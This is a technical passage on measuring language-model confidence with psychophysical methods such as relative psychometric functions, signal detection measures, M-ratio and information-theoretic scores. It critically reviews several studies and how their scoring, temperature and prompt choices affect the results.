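Experimenters can also take the stimulus scale out of the comparison. Maniscalco, Castaneda and colleagues, in *The relative psychometric function*, propose plotting confidence against performance. The experimenter still varies some stimulus property x and fits two curves, one for accuracy and one for average confidence:

accuracy = F₁(x)

confidence = F₂(x)

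Inverting the first curve gives the value of x that produces a given accuracy. Putting that value into the second gives the relative psychometric function:

confidence = F₂(F₁⁻¹(accuracy))

The result shows how confident the observer is at each level of accuracy, such as 70% or 80%, regardless of the stimulus needed to reach it. For example, two models that judge images at three levels of contrast difference can be compared at the same accuracy, even if they reach it at different contrast levels.

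| Contrast difference | Model A, accuracy | Model A, confidence | Model B, accuracy | Model B, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 62% | 70% | 64% |
| Medium | 70% | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| Large | 80% | 78% | 90% | 80% |

At every contrast difference, B is 2 points more confident than A, but it is also more accurate. At the same accuracy, B is 6 points less confident than A. When both are 70% accurate, A's confidence is 70% and B's is 64%, and when both are 80% accurate, A's is 78% and B's is 72%.

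Maniscalco and colleagues summarise each curve by its average confidence over a range of accuracy, which they calculate by dividing the area under the curve by the width of the range. Both observers must cover the range, which here runs from 70% to 80%. They prefer this to the common practice of matching two conditions at a single level of performance, because a difference in confidence at 70% accuracy may shrink or reverse at 90%. When they tested people with moving dots, the relation between confidence and performance changed with how densely the dots filled the screen.

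The method is most useful for language models when the same stimulus gives different models different amounts of usable evidence, which may happen with blur, morphs and numbers. Researchers can also use it to compare two kinds of evidence within one model. In the contrast task, for example, they could reduce accuracy to 80% once by blurring the patches and once by making their contrasts more similar, then check whether confidence is the same. If the model were more confident with the blurred patches, it would be failing to allow for the poor image quality.

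Over the range from 50% to 100% accuracy, a model that always reports 75% confidence has the same average confidence as one whose confidence always equals its accuracy. Researchers therefore need to look at the whole curve, especially if two curves cross. The method also fails when accuracy doesn't change with the stimulus, as with a model that gets every item right, because the curve relating accuracy to the stimulus then has no inverse. When a model strongly favours one answer, accuracy understates how well it can tell the stimuli apart, and d′ makes a better horizontal axis.

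## What stands in for internal noise and the decision criterion

In signal detection theory, internal noise explains why an observer's accuracy can fall between chance and perfect. The same stimulus produces different internal evidence on different trials, so the observer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. People's answers do vary in this way. In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) showed 60 people 480 noisy images of handwritten digits, twice each. On average, people gave a different answer the second time for 36% of the images.

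A language model that always picks its highest-scoring answer has no internal noise, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. If researchers show it the same image a thousand times, its hit rate for that image is either 0 or 1. The z value of either is infinite, so the formula for d′ gives no finite result. The logit difference is also the same every time, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers must therefore get variation from another source, and each substitute measures something different.

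### Many images of equal strength

Kumaran and colleagues used irrelevant differences between images in place of internal noise. In the shape task, for example, they moved the figure by up to six pixels and varied its size by up to 6%. Similarly, in experiments on human motion perception, the share of dots moving together sets the strength of the evidence, and the positions of the dots change from trial to trial.

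The spread in the model's scores then shows how much irrelevant detail affects its evidence. The spread depends on the images as well as the model. Moving the figures by twelve pixels instead of six would probably have made the "noise" larger and d′ smaller for the same model.

Comparisons with people are harder because people also have internal noise. Suppose two kinds of image produce average evidence two units apart, and irrelevant details in the images add variation with a standard deviation of 1. The model's d′ is then 2. A person who uses the images equally well, but whose internal noise also has a standard deviation of 1, has a total standard deviation of √2 and a d′ of 1.41. Showing each image twice, as Rafiei and colleagues did, helps to separate the two sources of variation, because only internal noise can change the answer when the same image is repeated.

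### Sampling at a higher temperature

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The model divides every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities. On a two-choice question where the logit difference in favour of A is D,

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−D/T))

Sampling an answer at temperature T is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8T to D and answering A whenever the total is positive. In the theory, the noise is in the evidence itself, but sampling adds it after the model has computed D. If an image produces a D of 2 and T is 1, the model answers A on 88% of runs and B on the other 12%, but D is 2 on every run. Repeated sampling of a one-word answer therefore can't show whether variation in the evidence predicts mistakes.

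When the model reasons before it answers, the sampled words become part of the text from which it computes its final scores, so two runs can reach the answer with different evidence. The spread across runs then measures how much the conclusion depends on the path the reasoning took. This makes it closer to internal noise than the spread from sampling an answer without reasoning.

Temperature is a poor substitute for the criterion. In experiments on people, researchers move the criterion by changing the payoffs, for instance by fining people for false alarms, and this shifts the psychometric curve to one side. On a two-choice question, raising the temperature instead flattens the curve around the same midpoint. The table shows how often a model answers A at three temperatures, and how often it does at T = 1 when the researcher adds 2 to A's logit.

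| Logit difference in favour of A | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, with 2 added to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% | 98% |

Only the last column resembles a change in payoffs. A researcher who has recorded the logit differences can make this change afterwards, by counting an answer as A whenever D exceeds some cut-off. Varying the cut-off traces the whole ROC curve without running the model again, which is impossible with people's button presses. To learn whether the model would move its own criterion when mistakes are penalized more heavily, researchers have to change the instructions, as with the risk warnings given to GPT-5.

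### A preregistered test of temperature

In March 2026, Cacioli published a preregistered test of whether temperature acts like a change in payoffs when the questions are open-ended. Three small models (Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B) each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 trials. Cacioli treated the average log-probability of each answer as the internal evidence and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. If temperature acted like a change in payoffs, the criterion would move and this separation would stay the same.

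As the temperature increased, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, while accuracy fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%. Taken at face value, the models became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones while making many more mistakes.

The analogy failed because temperature changes the answer being judged. That answer is the stimulus, and its log-probability is the evidence about whether it is right. Raising the temperature replaces some of the model's answers with others, whereas fining someone for false alarms doesn't change the tones or dots in the experiment. Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a change in how the log-probabilities are distributed, not to any gain in knowledge.

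A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at a low temperature, with an AUC of 0.75. A higher temperature then spoils 20 of the right answers by drawing improbable words. If the spoiled answers all score lower than the 40 remaining right ones, and those 40 are otherwise typical, the new AUC is

(40 × 0.75 + 20 × 1)/60 = 0.83

The 40 original mistakes are as hard to detect as before. The AUC rises only because the 20 new ones are easy.

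Another of Cacioli's analyses shows how closely log-probability is tied to the model's own wording. In most conditions, the models assigned the correct reference answers no higher probability than their own mistakes. Log-probability separated the reference answers from random wrong answers much better, with a sensitivity of 1.7 to 3.4. So the models had information about what was true, but the fluency of their own mistakes obscured it.

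The exact figures should be read with caution because the automated scorer missed 30% of the correct answers. When Cacioli checked the scorer against human judgments for the July version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. This contradicted Cacioli's assumption in March that the errors affected all conditions equally.

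Cacioli then rescored the same trials, along with those of a fourth model. Accuracy still fell as the temperature rose in all four models, so the main reason for rejecting the analogy holds. The rise in AUC is less certain, because the July version gives corrected values only at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, correcting the labels alone lowered Mistral's AUC from 0.855 to 0.792, a drop nearly as large as the smallest temperature effect reported in March.

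The July version does report how a related measure changes with temperature. This measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the log-probability removes. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, it varied by no more than 0.027 in three of the models. In the base version of Llama, it varied by 0.103, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. The March result therefore looks fairly reliable for that model. For the two instruction-tuned models, the effect may be small or limited to the more extreme temperatures.

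Cacioli also tried to move the criterion with prompts that told the models to be bold or cautious. The cautious prompt shifted it by only 0.01 to 0.11 and reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. It also made Llama refuse about 11% of the questions and Mistral 8%. The shift may have been limited because these models are much smaller than GPT-5, but the task may matter as well. In a two-choice task, a cautious model can choose the safer answer more often, but a trivia question has no safer answer, so the model can only refuse.

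### Rewording the question

Researchers can also ask about the same image in different words. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested eight open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with 25 versions of the question "Is there a pattern on the image?" The images were noise filtered to contain mainly coarse or mainly fine detail, at 160 levels of contrast. For each wording and level of detail, the researchers defined the threshold as the contrast at which the model said "yes" half the time, and sensitivity as 1 divided by the threshold.

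This threshold depends on how willing the model is to say "yes" as well as on how well it sees. Suppose blank images produce internal evidence with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and patterned images at contrast x raise the mean to d′(x). The model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off k, so

P(yes) = Φ(d′(x) − k)

This is one half exactly when d′(x) = k, so the cut-off determines how visible the pattern must be at the threshold. In the table, d′ rises in proportion to contrast for all three observers.

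| Observer | d′ at contrast 0.1 | Cut-off k | "Yes" to blank images | Threshold | Sensitivity (1/threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and willing | 2 | 1 | 16% | 0.05 | 20 |
| Sharp and cautious | 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Dull and willing | 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.10 | 10 |

The second observer sees twice as well as the third, but they have the same threshold. Only their answers to blank images show the difference. The study's contrast levels started at zero, so its data should include those answers, although the fitted curve doesn't use them.

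The researchers found that wording strongly affected the estimates. They measured this by how often a model's answers changed between wordings, not by how far the thresholds moved, so the size of the shift in contrast units is unknown. The InternVL 2.5 models were among the least consistent, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was more consistent. A model that said "yes" to everything would be perfectly consistent, so consistency isn't necessarily a good sign.

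Some of the wordings also changed the question. One asked whether there was "a noise" on the image, and another whether there was "a design". Every image with any contrast consisted of noise, so "yes" to the first and "no" to the second would be sensible answers to the same picture. Asking for an "evident" pattern instead of a "detectable" one might reasonably raise the criterion. Variation between wordings therefore mixes changes in meaning, changes in criterion and instability, so it is a poor substitute for sensory noise. Pooling the answers would be worse, because if each wording produced a sharp jump from "no" to "yes" at a different contrast, the pooled curve would rise gently, as if the model had noisy vision.

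The researchers avoided this by fitting each wording separately and then averaging the sensitivities. But a plain average gives the most permissive wordings the most influence. For example, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.10 correspond to sensitivities of 100 and 10, which average to 55. A sensitivity of 55 corresponds to a threshold of 0.018, much closer to the permissive wording's 0.01 than to the strict wording's 0.10.

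### Forced choice and swapped labels

A forced-choice question removes the willingness to say "yes". The researcher shows a patterned image beside a blank one and asks which has the pattern. The observer can now compare the two amounts of evidence directly, so no cut-off for "yes" enters the decision. The difference between the two has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, which gives

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

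At a contrast of 0.1, the two sharp observers in the table would both get 92% right, and the dull one 76%.

An observer may still prefer one side. If the dull observer leans towards the left image by one unit of evidence, it gets 92% right when the pattern is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The average is 71%, below the 76% it would get without the preference. But averaging the z values of the two proportions, 1.41 and 0, gives 0.71, and multiplying that by √2 recovers the true d′ of 1.

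Language models may also prefer one of the labels. In the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues had the model answer with the letter M for the left patch and V for the right on half of the trials, and reversed the letters on the rest. Let e be the evidence for the right patch, s a preference for the right side and l a preference for the letter V. The logit differences in favour of the right patch are then

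with V for the right patch: D₁ = e + s + l

with M for the right patch: D₂ = e + s − l

Their average is e + s, so the letter preference cancels but the side preference remains. Swapping the patches as well reverses the sign of e and leaves s unchanged, so the researcher can separate e from s too.

The size task used the words "above" and "below", so there were no arbitrary letters to swap, and Qwen's lean towards the upper circle could have come from the word or from the position. Swapping letters did not help with the CLEVR scenes, because Qwen preferred the meaning "yes" whichever letter stood for it. Those questions asked whether an object was present, so there was no second image to choose instead. Forced choice can also fail when a preference is very strong, as Gemma 4's was in the size task.

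### Noise inside the network

Rafiei and colleagues introduce noise before the decision, as the theory does. Their model, RTNet, is an image classifier whose connection weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are probability distributions instead of fixed values. At each step, it draws a new set of weights, processes the image again and adds the result to a running total for each digit. It answers when one total reaches a threshold, and the number of steps serves as its response time. The variation in its answers reflects how much its evidence changes when the weights vary within the range training left open.

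The 60 people chose among the digits 1 to 8 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, with instructions to be either fast or accurate. The researchers trained 60 copies of RTNet from different random starting weights and adjusted the image noise and the threshold to match people's average accuracy. They did the same with three networks that have no internal noise. RTNet changed its answer on 20% of the images when shown them again. People changed their answers more often than RTNet, but both did so more on difficult images and under time pressure.

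The researchers then tested how well each network predicted individual people's results image by image. The table gives this as a percentage of the noise ceiling, which is how well the average of the other 59 people's results predicted the same person's.

| Network | Accuracy | Response time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| CNet | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| BLNet | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
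| MSDNet | 16.1% | 50% | 51.3% |

RTNet did best on all three measures. However, these figures combine easy and difficult images and both sets of instructions, so a network scores somewhat better on confidence just by being less confident when the images are noisier. Within each of the four conditions, RTNet did not predict confidence significantly better than BLNet or MSDNet. Noisy weights may therefore matter more for reproducing people's inconsistency than for predicting which images make them confident.

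Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, used RTNet to compare seven ways of turning the final evidence into a confidence rating. For each person, they fitted three cut-offs that divided a continuous score into four ratings. The gap in raw evidence between the two leading digits fitted people's ratings best, and the calculated probability of the chosen digit fitted worst. The best-fitting rule closely resembles the logit difference that Kumaran and colleagues measured, so a model whose confidence ratings followed raw evidence instead of a probability might depart from the ideal in the same way people do.

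Adding this kind of noise to an already trained language model would be harder. Rafiei and colleagues note that random weights would hurt the accuracy of the other three networks much more than RTNet's, because only RTNet averages the noise out over repeated steps. A language model that answers in a single step would lose accuracy for the same reason.

### Sixty runs of one model

Because sampling is random, repeated runs of one model can look like a large group of participants. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) counts 60 runs of each model as 60 "LLM-participants", and adding runs shrinks its standard errors. But all 60 runs use the same weights, so they are more like one person taking the test 60 times than 60 people each taking it once.

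Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. Psychophysicists have long studied a few observers very thoroughly, as Sanders and colleagues did with their click experiment. Thousands of calls can likewise give a precise description of one model. They say little about how much other models differ from it. If m models each complete n runs, the standard error for models in general is

√(σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mn))

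where σ_B is the standard deviation between models and σ_W the standard deviation between runs of the same model. Suppose these are 10 and 20 percentage points. For one model with 60 runs, a calculation that treats the runs as separate participants gives a standard error of 2.6 points, when the correct figure is 10.3. Going to 6,000 runs reduces the first figure to 0.26 and the second only to 10.0. Ten models with 60 runs each bring it down to 3.3.

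The same reasoning applies to questions. Sampling a model a thousand times on each of ten questions gives a good estimate of how it handles those ten, but ten thousand different questions would give a much better estimate of how it handles others. At a temperature of zero, the repeated samples would add no information.

The 60 copies of RTNet imitate 60 people better, because each learned its own weights. They still shared one design and one set of training images, so they probably differed less than people do. Few researchers could afford to train a large language model 60 times, so the practical alternative is to test models from several developers and report each one separately.

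## Whether two-choice measures hold when many answers are possible

Psychologists designed meta-d′ for experiments in which every trial is one of two kinds, such as a red urn or a blue one, and the observer says which. A model answering "Who painted *Guernica*?" chooses among a vast number of possible answers. Every question also has a right answer, so there are no trials without a signal, such as a blank image in a pattern-detection experiment. The answers therefore have no hit rate or false alarm rate, and there is no d′ to divide meta-d′ by.

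Type 2 AUROC still works, because it needs only a confidence value for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. But researchers lose M-ratio's correction for task ability. Liu and colleagues count this among the limits of signal detection measures, which usually need a restricted set of responses or an outside judgment of correctness.

Cacioli computed M-ratio anyway in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, then replaced it in the second, dated July 2026. Mistral ranked last of four small models for efficiency in the first version and first in the second, although both versions use the same answers. The data are the 168,000 answers that Mistral and the two versions of Llama gave in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, plus 56,000 from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Confidence is again the average log-probability of an answer's tokens.

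### Why M-ratio settles near 1

To compute an M-ratio from open-ended answers, a researcher has to invent a two-choice task. Right and wrong answers become the two kinds of stimulus, and the model's confidence becomes its response. High confidence then counts as a hit if the answer is right and a false alarm if it is wrong.

But the researcher also uses the same confidence values as the ratings for estimating meta-d′. In an ordinary experiment, the observer gives an answer and a rating, and M-ratio compares the information in the two. Here the ratio's numerator and denominator both come from one table of correctness against confidence.

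Suppose the confidence values for right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, with centres 0.2 standard deviations apart. The model's confidence is then nearly useless, but d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.2, so M-ratio is 1. If the centres are 2 standard deviations apart, confidence is very informative, but M-ratio is still 1 because both quantities are 2.

Apart from sampling error, the ratio differs from 1 only if the two curves have different shapes. Cacioli found that M-ratio ranked the results in nearly the same order as the slope of the z-transformed ROC curve, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Mistral came last in the first version because it had the lowest slope on trivia questions. The ranking reflected how widely confidence varied among right and wrong answers, not how well confidence distinguished between them.

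### Confidence measured in bits

The second version replaced M-ratio with a measure from information theory. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring how much an observer's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If a proportion p of answers are right, that uncertainty, or entropy, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all of them are. The mutual information between correctness and confidence is the entropy before seeing the confidence minus the average entropy afterwards. Cacioli divides it by the starting entropy:

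normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

A value of 0 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that it removes all uncertainty about correctness. The formula doesn't require exactly two possible answers or normal distributions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Proportion right | Entropy |
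|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 5 | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| Low | 15 | 35 | 30% | 0.881 bits |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.971 bits |

Half the answers are in each confidence group, so the average entropy after seeing the confidence is 0.675 bits. Confidence has removed 0.296 of the original 0.971 bits, or 30%. For comparison, one person in Dayan's examples judged which way a striped patch tilted and was right 86% of the time. With ratings divided into high and low, that person's confidence removed 0.094 of 0.593 bits, or 16%.

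On this measure, Mistral scored highest on trivia questions (0.328), followed by the base version of Llama (0.292), the instruction-tuned version (0.276) and Gemma (0.143). On a second set of questions, Mistral was again first and Gemma last, but the instruction-tuned Llama ranked above the base version.

The new measure avoids M-ratio's flaw, but it doesn't separate the quality of an observer's confidence from its sensitivity to the evidence, which M-ratio was designed to do. Consider two ideal observers on a two-choice task, both with an M-ratio of 1. The one with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time. According to Dayan, its confidence carries 0.052 bits about correctness, out of an entropy of 0.89, so its normalised information is only 0.06. The same calculation for an observer with a d′ of 2 gives 0.117 out of 0.631, or 0.19. Both make the best possible use of their evidence, but the second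 scores three times as high because dividing by the entropy adjusts for how often the observer is right, not for how hard its mistakes are to detect.

Dayan also describes a version that corrects for this by dividing by the information available to an ideal observer with the same d′. It agrees closely with M-ratio in Dayan's data on people, but it requires a d′, which open-ended questions don't provide. Cacioli acknowledges that this leaves open a simpler explanation for Gemma's low score. A more accurate model may make fewer blatant mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are plausible ones on which its confidence was reasonably high.

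For these four models, the new measure was also no more informative than AUROC. In the second version, the models' entropies of correctness were within 2.4% of one another, so dividing by them changed little, and the models ranked in the same order on both measures.

Normalised information has other limits as well:

- It ignores direction. If the "high" and "low" labels in the example were swapped, most high-confidence answers would be wrong, but the score would still be 0.30. AUROC would fall below 0.5 and reveal the problem.
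- Like AUROC and M-ratio, it ignores the size of the ratings.
- It depends on how the researcher groups the ratings. In one of Dayan's simulations, moving the boundaries between four groups raised the information from 0.10 to 0.12 bits. Using more groups also tends to raise it, so scores from studies with different groupings are hard to compare.
- In small samples it is too high, because chance differences between groups look like information. Cacioli shuffles the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracts the information that appears by chance.

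Cacioli supports the new measure by citing *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, which tested this family of measures on people matching faces. That is useful evidence that the measures work for human ratings, but it doesn't address the difficulty of comparing language models that make different kinds of mistakes.

### Right answers marked wrong

Mistral's first place also depends on the automated scoring of the answers, which was unreliable in the temperature test. The scorer accepted an answer if it exactly matched a listed one or was at least 85% similar to it. It calculated similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both answers. If the listed answer were "Paris", the scorer would reject "The capital is Paris", because the two are only 40% similar. It could also accept a wrong answer, since "Elizabeth I" and "Elizabeth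 II" are 96% similar.

Errors of this kind can make confidence look better or worse. In the example of 100 answers, suppose the scorer misses 10 of the 60 right answers, all from the 15 right answers with low confidence. The low-confidence group then appears to have 5 right and 45 wrong, and the normalised information rises from 0.30 to 0.53. If the scorer instead misses 10 right answers regardless of confidence, the normalised information falls to about 0.19. The first pattern would arise if the scorer tended to reject answers in unusual wording, because unusual wording also lowers the log-probability. Confidence would then be correlated with the scorer's errors as well as with whether the answers are right.

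Two findings held when the measure changed. The first is the temperature result, that confidence stays about equally informative in three of the four models while accuracy falls. The second is that confidence is more informative in some subjects than in others, with arts and literature highest for all four models. For instruction-tuned Llama, the normalised information was 0.33 in arts and literature and 0.16 in science and technology. Some of this difference could come from the scorer, if it handles names better than technical terms.

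Cacioli had preregistered the hypotheses for three of the models, but in terms of M-ratio. Testing them with another measure was right once M-ratio had failed, but the preregistration therefore offers less protection against choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

### A compressed model

M-ratio also produced a surprising result about quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. In a 2026 experiment, instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B answered the same 3,000 questions in a compressed format and at 16-bit precision. Its M-ratio for arts and literature was the lowest of four subjects in the compressed format (0.61) and the highest at 16 bits (1.54). For geography, M-ratio was 1.21 in the compressed format and 0.80 at 16 bits. The experiment's conclusion was that quantisation changes which subjects a model monitors well.

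The subjects ranked in the same order by type 2 AUROC in both formats, which suggests that the rearrangement came from M-ratio. Another reason for doubt is that Cacioli's second version, which used the same model in the same compressed format, found that confidence was most informative in arts and literature, the subject that had ranked last by M-ratio. M-ratios so far from 1 could come from differences in the spread of confidence or from the limited number of questions in each subject.

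The published abstract does not reflect Cacioli's reasons for dropping M-ratio. It still presents the M-ratios as evidence of a rearrangement, although it places the change in M-ratio's normalisation and describes AUROC-based systems as safer. In the same experiment, Cacioli tried to improve the model's self-evaluation by training it on the subject that had appeared weak by M-ratio. All four preregistered predictions failed, which would be unsurprising if the subject had never been weak.

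Researchers who need M-ratio for factual questions could turn them into a real two-choice task. They would show the model either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one, have it label the answer "true" or "false", and then have it rate its confidence in that label. The wrong answers would serve the same purpose as blank images, and d′ and meta-d′ would come from separate responses. The result would measure how well the model judges answers it is given, which may differ from how well it judges its own.

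### Evidence for the chosen answer and against it

Additional possible answers can also change what ideal confidence looks like. In many experiments, people weigh the evidence for both options equally when they choose, but their confidence depends mostly on the evidence for the option they chose. Psychologists call this the positive evidence bias. If an experimenter strengthens the evidence for both options equally, people become more confident but no more accurate.

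Many psychologists have treated the bias as a flaw or a shortcut. Kozyra, O’Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, show that it can arise without either. In their model, an observer considers k possible stimuli and receives a separate piece of evidence, x, for each. The evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is μ for the true stimulus and 0 for the others. The observer must answer with one of the first two stimuli, but calculates confidence over all k. If all are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the chosen answer a a probability of

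confidence = e^(μxₐ) / (e^(μx₁) + e^(μx₂) + … + e^(μxₖ))

The table shows this probability when μ is 1 and the evidence for each of the other stimuli is 0.

| Evidence for the chosen answer | Evidence for the rejected answer | Confidence, 2 possibilities | Confidence, 10 possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 41% |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 65% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 45% |
| 3 | 2 | 73% | 57% |

With two possible answers, adding one unit of evidence for the chosen answer raises confidence from 73% to 88%, and so does removing one unit for the rejected answer. With ten possible answers, adding the unit raises confidence by 24 percentage points, but removing one raises it by only 4. Adding a unit for both the chosen and rejected answers has no effect on confidence when there are two possible answers, but raises it from 41% to 57% when there are ten.

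This happens because the rejected answer accounts for only part of the doubt. When the evidence is 2 and 1, the observer with ten possibilities assigns a 59% chance to the chosen answer being wrong, but only 15% to the rejected answer being right. Evidence against the rejected answer can remove at most that 15%, and part of what is removed goes to the other eight possibilities. Evidence for the chosen answer lowers the probability of all nine alternatives. For small changes, confidence is therefore 59/15, or about 3.9, times as sensitive to evidence for the chosen answer as to evidence for the rejected one. With only two possibilities, the chance that the chosen answer is wrong equals the chance that the rejected one is right, so the ratio is always 1.

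The extra possibilities don't affect the choice, because the observer still picks whichever of the two allowed answers has more evidence. Accuracy is therefore Φ(μ/√2), or 76% when μ is 1, however many possibilities there are. But Kozyra and colleagues found that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well as the number of possibilities grows, so metacognitive efficiency falls. A low M-ratio in a two-choice task may therefore mean that the observer was considering answers the experimenter had excluded, rather than that its confidence was noisy.

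Whether the bias is rational depends on what the observer has reason to believe. If the other eight stimuli might appear, the last column of the table is correct. If the observer knows that only two can appear, it should ignore the rest, and the bias disappears. An observer that keeps considering stimuli it knows are impossible is making a mistake, though a different one from ignoring evidence against its choice. Such an observer would also be underconfident, so the theory does not explain a model that is both biased towards positive evidence and overconfident.

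An experiment that Kozyra and colleagues cite gives the theory some support by showing that the bias can reverse when the question changes. People asked to report the less valuable of two items gave more weight to evidence about the item they had not picked. The theory predicts this reversal, but a fixed asymmetry in how people perceive the items would not easily produce it.

Other researchers doubt that the bias is needed to explain confidence. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* points out that the evidence for the bias comes mainly from comparisons with a single rival model. When researchers compare more models, those with extra noise in confidence, or with confidence that also depends on how visible the stimulus is, usually fit better. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* tested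 four models of rational observers. Two reproduced the bias people show when choosing between stimuli, but none explained why people were more confident that a bright stimulus was present when another stimulus was unusually dark.

### Networks that classify digits

Artificial networks can acquire the same bias when researchers train them only to be accurate. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023), Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues trained image classifiers with two outputs, one for the answer and one for the probability that the answer was right. They then compared faint images with little noise to strong images with a lot of noise, adjusting the two so that accuracy was equal. The networks were more confident with the strong, noisy images, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of objects. The same was true in a task with tilted patterns, where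 the networks learned from rewards and showed low confidence by taking a small guaranteed reward instead of answering.

Webb and colleagues trace the bias to the training images, whose contrast varied. They used another network to reduce each image to two numbers. For two classes of digit, these numbers formed elongated distributions that pointed about 51 degrees apart. With distributions like these, the difference between the evidence for the two answers is no longer the best guide to confidence. An ideal observer that knew the distributions showed the same bias as the networks. When all the training images had the same contrast, the angle shrank to 11 degrees.

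Kozyra and colleagues used the same kind of network to test whether the number of possible answers affects the bias. They trained networks on between two and ten of the digits and set the signal and noise so that each network got 55% right in both conditions. The bias grew with the number of digits, and a logarithmic curve fitted the growth better than a straight line, which is consistent with their formula.

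Matching accuracy at 55% is a weakness of this test. A network that has learned two digits would get 50% right by guessing, while one that has learned ten would get 10%. Networks that had learned more digits therefore had to tell them apart much better to reach the same accuracy, and that could have affected the bias. Kozyra and colleagues repeated the experiment at accuracies of up to 75%, but accuracy from guessing still differed between networks. The test also departs from the theory because the networks could answer with any digit they had learned, while the theory's observer had only two possible answers.

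In a further experiment, the researchers trained the image-processing part of the network on all ten digits, froze it, and then trained the outputs on two to ten digits. The bias grew with the number of digits the outputs were trained on. When the researchers kept the outputs at two digits and varied how many the image-processing part had learned, the bias shrank slightly as that number grew. So the number of possible answers seems to matter more than how many digits the image-processing part was trained on.

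The formula predicts no bias with two possibilities, but even when the output was limited to two digits, confidence averaged 72% for the strong, noisy images and 70% for the faint ones. The number of alternatives therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The varied contrast of the training images may account for the rest.

### Which possibilities a language model considers

The formula for the ideal observer's confidence has the same form as the one that turns a language model's logits into token probabilities. Researchers can therefore create or remove the bias by their choice of output score. The logit difference compares only the two candidate answers, so it gives them equal weight. The probability of the chosen token also depends on every other token the model could produce. If tokens other than the two candidates have a substantial share of the probability, raising both candidates'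 logits by the same amount raises the chosen answer's probability but leaves the logit difference unchanged. Recording both values on each trial would show how much the other tokens matter.

With stated confidence, nobody can see which alternatives the model is considering, but a prompt can restrict them. Suppose reports disagree about the month in which a river flooded, all twelve months start out equally likely, and each report makes the month it names twice as likely relative to any other. Four reports say March and two say April. The probability of March is then

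2⁴ / (2⁴ + 2² + 10) = 53%

Two more reports for each month raise the probability of March to 71%. If the prompt says that the flood happened in either March or April, that probability is 80% with or without the extra reports, because March stays two reports ahead.

A model whose confidence rises in the open version but not in the restricted one is allowing for other months only when they are possible answers. If its confidence rises just as much in the restricted version, it is either giving too little weight to the reports for April or still assigning probability to months that the prompt has ruled out. Asking it to divide 100% among the twelve months would help tell these mistakes apart.

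## How the confidence scale limits what can be measured

In an experiment like the flood test, a change in a model's confidence shows up only if its rating changes. When GPT-4.1-nano rated its confidence almost as high with moderate evidence as with strong evidence in the medical cases, it may have barely distinguished the two, or it may have distinguished them and still given the same round number.

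Suppose a model's underlying confidence follows the evidence perfectly, and each step of evidence adds 1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that its answer is right. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model reports only 90, 95 or 100, whichever is nearest to its underlying confidence. On a scale from 0 to 20, it uses every whole number.

| Log-odds | Probability of being right | Rating, 0 to 100 | Rating, 0 to 20 |
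|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 90 | 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 90 | 18 |
| 3 | 95% | 95 | 19 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 100 | 20 |

The 0–100 ratings are flat at the top of the table because the model rounds, and at the bottom because they have reached the ceiling. The chance of a mistake falls by more than half between the last two rows, but neither scale shows the drop.

Rounding distorts averages less than it distorts single ratings. If underlying confidence varies from trial to trial, stronger evidence moves more ratings from 90 to 95, so the average still rises. But averaging cannot recover differences between answers that all get 100. Researchers should therefore plot how often the model gives each rating, as well as the average.

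### Three favourite numbers

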